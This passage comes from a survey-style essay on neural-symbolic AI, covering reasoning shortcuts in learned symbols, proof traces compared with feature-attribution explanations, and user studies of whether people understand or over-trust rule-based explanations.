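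In an example from Takemura and colleagues, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each digit belongs to exactly one output. The rules require only that the first and fourth outputs add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. To repair the task, they add constraints until only the intended assignment remains. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2, and the first and fourth can then be 0 and 3 in either order. This leaves two assignments, although the paper gives four. Fixing the first output as 0 then rules out the last unintended assignment.

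Checking only whether exchanging two meanings breaks the rules is simpler, but it can miss shortcuts in which three or more meanings change places in a cycle. The full check is coNP-complete, like checking extracted rules against a network, and finding the smallest repair is also hard. A developer may therefore get an answer for ten digits but not for a large vocabulary.

These checks apply to the task rather than to a particular model, so a trained model may have learned the correct meanings even if they find shortcuts. Finding out requires some images with concept labels. Concept collapse, a common measure, uses such labels to detect when a network maps several concepts to the same symbol, but it can't detect swapped symbols, because each concept still has its own.

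### Large pretrained models

Large models trained on images and text may partly help with the problem, because they learn what "pedestrian" refers to before anyone adds rules. Marconato and colleagues think such training partly replaces both concept labels and training on multiple tasks. To match huge numbers of images with captions, a model probably has to distinguish basic properties such as colour and shape. Developers can use a pretrained model as the network that supplies the symbols, or ask it to label concepts for a smaller network.

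The survey also cites two studies from 2025 which found that vision-language models fail to identify some basic visual concepts, so the labels they supply can be wrong. It cites another 2025 study in which Stein and colleagues asked language models to solve tasks by producing symbols together with a program that uses them. The models sometimes produced symbols that did not match the input but still led to high accuracy. These "symbol hallucinations", as Stein and colleagues call them, resemble reasoning shortcuts, although no fixed set of rules causes them.

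Newer models may well recognise more concepts correctly, which would make them better and cheaper labellers. But if developers then train such a model only on the final answers, the loss still doesn't penalise a change in the symbols' meaning that keeps the answers right. It is an open question whether pretrained models themselves learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

### What a reader can still trust

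Rules still serve some purposes when a model has learned a shortcut. A model with a separate reasoner still draws valid conclusions from its symbols, and a shortcut, by definition, leaves its answers on the training task correct. The shortcut therefore doesn't matter to a user who only wants correct answers that comply with the rules, on data like the training data. Extracted rules can also still be completely faithful descriptions of how the symbols lead to the answers.

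Using extracted rules as statements about the world, editing them, or reusing the network in another task requires correct symbols. One way to establish that the symbols are correct is to show that the task allows no shortcuts. A theorem in Marconato and colleagues' survey then guarantees that a model with a suitable reasoner, such as DeepProbLog's, has the right symbols if it fits the answers perfectly. Real models rarely fit perfectly, so it is still worth checking the symbols against labelled examples. Using a probe to find information about pedestrians elsewhere in the network can't replace this check, because the rules may not use that information.

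The guarantee is harder to obtain when the model learns its rules as well as its symbols, as concept bottleneck models and many extraction methods do. In the survey's example, a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. Suppose the model reads even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learns to subtract the second symbol from the first. It correctly outputs 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two digits of the same kind, but it outputs −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The symbols distinguish even from odd correctly but the rule is wrong, so concept labels alone would not reveal the fault.

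Even when shortcuts remain, statements that are true under every optimal reading are safe. "The car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is safe because swapping the two concepts does not change it. The same swap would change the cause given in "The car stopped because of a red light", so that statement is not safe. For a small vocabulary, developers could use a solver to list the possible readings and check whether a proposed edit has the same effect under all of them. The ambulance exception would fail this check, so before adding it they would have to confirm with labelled images that the network distinguishes pedestrians from red lights.

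## What extracted rules explain, and to whom

Rules can describe a network faithfully, using symbols with the right meanings, and still be useless to the person reading them. Garcez and Lamb ask whether an explanation is for an expert or a lay person, and why that person wants it. They mention people who distrust the system, want a different outcome or question the standards behind it, and patients who may be content without an explanation.

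### One decision explained in two ways

Suppose the fire alarm now also controls the doors, using four rules.

1. There is a fire risk if there is smoke and nobody is cooking.
2. There is a fire risk if someone presses the button.
3. The siren sounds if there is a fire risk and no maintenance work.
4. The doors unlock if the siren sounds.

One day there is smoke, nobody is cooking, nobody presses the button and there is no maintenance work. The doors unlock, and a proof trace lists the facts and rules that lead to this conclusion.

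| Step | What it uses | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smoke, nobody cooking | 1 | fire risk |
| 2 | fire risk, no maintenance work | 3 | siren |
| 3 | siren | 4 | doors unlock |

A more common kind of explanation lists the important input features, as does SHAP, which Wagner and Garcez used on loan decisions. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output. If each of the four facts independently has a 50% chance of being true before we learn it, the doors have a 31% chance of unlocking. Learning all four raises this to 100%, and SHAP divides the increase among them as follows, in rounded percentage points.

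| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| No maintenance work | +36 |
| Smoke | +23 |
| Nobody cooking | +23 |
| No button press | −14 |

"No maintenance work" comes first in the list, although few people would give it as the reason the doors unlocked. It scores highly because maintenance blocks both routes to the siren, while smoke matters for only one of them. The list also doesn't show how the features combine, so a reader can't tell whether smoke alone would have been enough.

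Both explanations help show why the doors unlocked, but only the trace gives the steps. Explaining why the doors didn't unlock is harder. If someone is cooking the next day and the doors stay locked despite the smoke, there is no proof to display. We have to check every rule that could have unlocked the doors and find the condition that failed. Rule 1 failed because someone was cooking, and rule 2 because nobody pressed the button. A feature list would give both facts negative scores, without showing that changing either one would have unlocked the doors.

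To answer "what if?", we change a fact and run the rules again, because the trace may leave out rules that matter once the fact changes. For example, if someone starts cooking, step 1 fails, but the doors will still unlock if someone presses the button, which is not in the trace. *Π-NeSy* (2025) describes a neural-symbolic system that adds "even if" statements to its justifications. For the alarm, one would be "even if nobody presses the button, the doors unlock".

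Garcez and Lamb see no reason to doubt that a network with a symbolic description can support what-if questions. But these questions often involve unusual combinations of inputs, and researchers may not have measured the fidelity of the extracted rules on them.

### How long real traces are

Garcez and Lamb address the objection that a large knowledge base is no easier to understand than a large network. They reply that each decision still has its own trace, but this helps only if the trace is short enough to read.

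*Evonne* (2022), which presents a tool for displaying proofs, reports that ontologies (collections of logical definitions and facts) are often very large, but that the proof of a single consequence is usually manageable. A deep mathematical theorem, by contrast, may need a very long proof from very few axioms.

*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) defines a proof's size as the number of statements in it, and its depth as the longest path from a starting statement to the conclusion. The proof about the doors has size nine (three facts, three rules and three conclusions) and depth three. But a conclusion may have many proofs. A justification is a minimal set of starting statements that entails the conclusion, and in the worst case the number of justifications grows exponentially. If a conclusion needs ten intermediate results and each can be derived in two independent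 ways, there are 1,024 justifications. Someone who asks why the conclusion holds needs only one of them, but someone who wants to prevent it has to break them all.

Traces through extracted rules vary more. TREPAN's trees had about ten internal nodes, so no decision took more than about ten tests. Cavalcante and Rocha's rules for scientific papers were also short, but their conditions referred to a set that could contain thousands of words.

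Rules extracted layer by layer can be worse, because a complete trace of one decision may rest on many facts, as many as 625 in the earlier four-layer example. Tracing a single decision then saves nothing, since the trace contains every rule behind that output. Garcez and Lamb's reply therefore holds when there are many shallow rules and each decision uses a few of them, but not when the rules form a deep chain and each decision uses most of them.

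Length is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) concludes that a proof's size is not enough to judge how hard users will find it.

### What happens before the first step

The trace for the doors starts from "there is smoke". If a network derived that symbol from a camera image, the trace can't show whether the network responded to smoke, steam or a dirty lens, which is the limit that Marra and colleagues point out. In a model that takes images as input, most of the computation happens before the trace begins.

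Marra and colleagues regard such models as interpretable by design if the complexity of the reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing to the model and its users. A trace with 625 facts may be too complex to meet the first condition, and a reasoning shortcut violates the second. Marra and colleagues suggest other methods for the neural part, such as looking for circuits. A user who wants a full account of one decision would have to read both a proof and an analysis of activations, which require different expertise.

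### Can people follow the rules?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how the shape of a rule set affects the people who use it. They wrote rules about aliens' favourite foods and suitable medicines, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed the answers of the 52 to 70 who met their criteria, mainly by passing the practice questions. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether changing one input would change that recommendation's correctness.

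The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time that people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more newly defined concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out inside the rules instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

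Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant in both versions, and repetition had no significant effect in either. The number of rules and the length of their conclusions had significant effects in only one version. Lage and colleagues write that this was the food version, but their p-values indicate the medicine version. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, possibly because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

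What-if questions were much harder than predictions in the experiments on rule length. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, and their odds of answering correctly were less than a quarter as high. Explicit rules make it possible to answer such questions, but it may be better for software to rerun the rules than for users to do it in their heads.

Lage and colleagues' participants were slower when groups of conditions had names, which complicates Stan and colleagues' common recommendation to group conditions into higher-level concepts because people can keep only about seven items in mind. The concepts were new to the participants, and familiar ones may work better. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made predictions faster. If so, "fire risk" could help a reader of the alarm's rules, while an unnamed neural concept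 like NeTheR's N would be a burden.

The best format for rules depends on the task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than rules joined by "else", where each rule applies only if all earlier ones fail. In another study, structured text worked better than trees or tables for finding specific conditions. In a third, trees worked better than a table for simulating investment strategies.

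Extracted rules may also contain more conditions than people are willing to consider together. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), domain experts who explored such rules looked at no more than one or two features at once.

Shorter rules are not necessarily more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, 2018) collected about 3,000 crowdsourced judgments and found no strong preference for simple rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. A longer rule may seem to offer more reasons, even if it is harder to apply. So asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one they understand.

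*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) uses a stricter measure, the change in people's accuracy on new cases after they study an explanation. An explanation can do harm by lowering that accuracy. The follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), reports that explanations from learned logic programs had both good and bad effects, depending on how complex the rules were to describe and to carry out.

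### Do people notice when the model is wrong?

Someone who can follow a model's rules may still trust them too much. Stan and colleagues describe experiments with 3,800 participants by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers, in which people who saw a transparent model were less able to detect and correct its sizable mistakes, apparently because of information overload. Lage and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the same research, on house prices, black-box models were harder to predict than transparent ones.

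Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested rules alongside other kinds of explanation. They asked 288 people, few of whom had experience with loans, to accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice cases. Each participant worked without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, or with the prediction and one explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals (changes that would reverse the prediction).

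Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions at the strict threshold Cau and Spano had set. Features and counterfactuals came close to that threshold, but rules did not. The AI's stated confidence had a much larger effect, since high confidence more than tripled the odds that people followed the AI. With about 48 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from rules, but it suggests that adding a rule to a prediction does not reliably improve lay people's decisions.

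When an explanation improves results, it may be only because people agree with the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's overall advice relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of cases, following it when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong. This rose to 66.9% when participants also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so always agreeing with it would have scored higher than any group did.

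*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and the accuracy of their decisions did not meaningfully change. Neither of these 2026 experiments tested logical rules, so they are only indirect evidence about proof traces. A trace gives the reader something definite to check, such as whether there really is smoke, but this helps only if the reader can check it and does.

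High fidelity doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people saw explanations of a simulated AI's behaviour on artificial time series. The explanations resembled lists of important features and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Fewer people could predict the AI's behaviour well when correctness was lower, but even with fully correct explanations, only some did much better than chance. Some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

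Bad explanations can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports tests with 1,150 people on explanations that highlight parts of an image. Uninformative highlighting made people worse at predicting the model's behaviour.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, reviewed 54 neural-symbolic papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of them about interpretability. They name only five papers (9%) with user studies. Stan and colleagues also found few studies with people among the 273 papers they reviewed.

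The figure for explainable AI as a whole may be even lower. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 253 contained particular terms for human testing. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had evaluated an explanation method with people. This is probably an underestimate, because they searched for terms such as "user evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", the most common name for such an experiment, and so could miss papers that used only that term. They calculate that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had tested with users.

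Testing logical explanations on the general public is difficult. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated logical formulas that describe what individual neurons detect. They all came from a pool of workers with proven skills in AI tasks, because the formulas were complex and raters had to understand the model's task. The study therefore did not measure how a patient or a loan applicant would judge such a formula.

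### Extracting an explanation or building a transparent model

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. In Michel–Delétie and Sarker's summary of her argument, an explanation added afterwards may not reflect how the system works and can therefore mislead. They also mention "fair-washing", in which such an explanation gives a fair-sounding reason for a biased decision.

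Sawant and Krejčí write that rules extracted from neural-symbolic models often explain an approximation of the model's decision boundary (the line between inputs that get different answers), not the computation inside the model. They still consider extraction useful, but for a purpose other than finding out which algorithm the network runs.

The case for extraction is strongest when the opaque model already exists. An auditor checking whether a bank's network discriminates has to examine that network, because studying a transparent replacement would not show whether the original discriminates. Garcez and Lamb note that many companies have removed gender and race from their data as a precaution, although other variables can stand in for them. Removing gender and race may hide a bias that extraction could have revealed. Leilani Gilpin and co-workers, whom Michel–Délétie and Sarker cite for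 the opposing view, accept explanations added afterwards as long as users learn about their limitations.

Part of the dispute is about accuracy. If transparent models were always less accurate, anyone who wanted good performance would have to use an opaque model and extract rules from it. Michel–Delétie and Sarker agree with Rudin that transparency does not systematically reduce accuracy, because many of the papers they reviewed claimed the best results yet on their tasks. This is weak evidence, since researchers choose their tasks and seldom publish failures. Individual results are mixed. Padalkar and Gupta's rule-based vision transformer was more accurate than the standard one, but the rules for classifying ten kinds of room were less accurate than an ordinary CNN.

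The choice also depends on the inputs. When they already have clear meanings, as in a loan application, people can inspect a transparent model from start to finish, and Rudin's argument is strong if the model's accuracy is similar. With images, a model that is "transparent by design" usually still relies on an opaque network to produce its symbols.

Research has been moving towards transparency by design. Stan and colleagues counted 37 studies of extraction from 2020 to 2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025. Over the same periods, studies of systems that combine neural and symbolic parts from the start rose from 46 to 69, and studies that add symbolic knowledge during training rose from 18 to 42.

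Models designed to be explainable need testing with people as much as extracted rules do. Suh and colleagues found papers that claimed to need no human experiments because their method was explainable by design. But people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments failed to catch a transparent model's mistakes.
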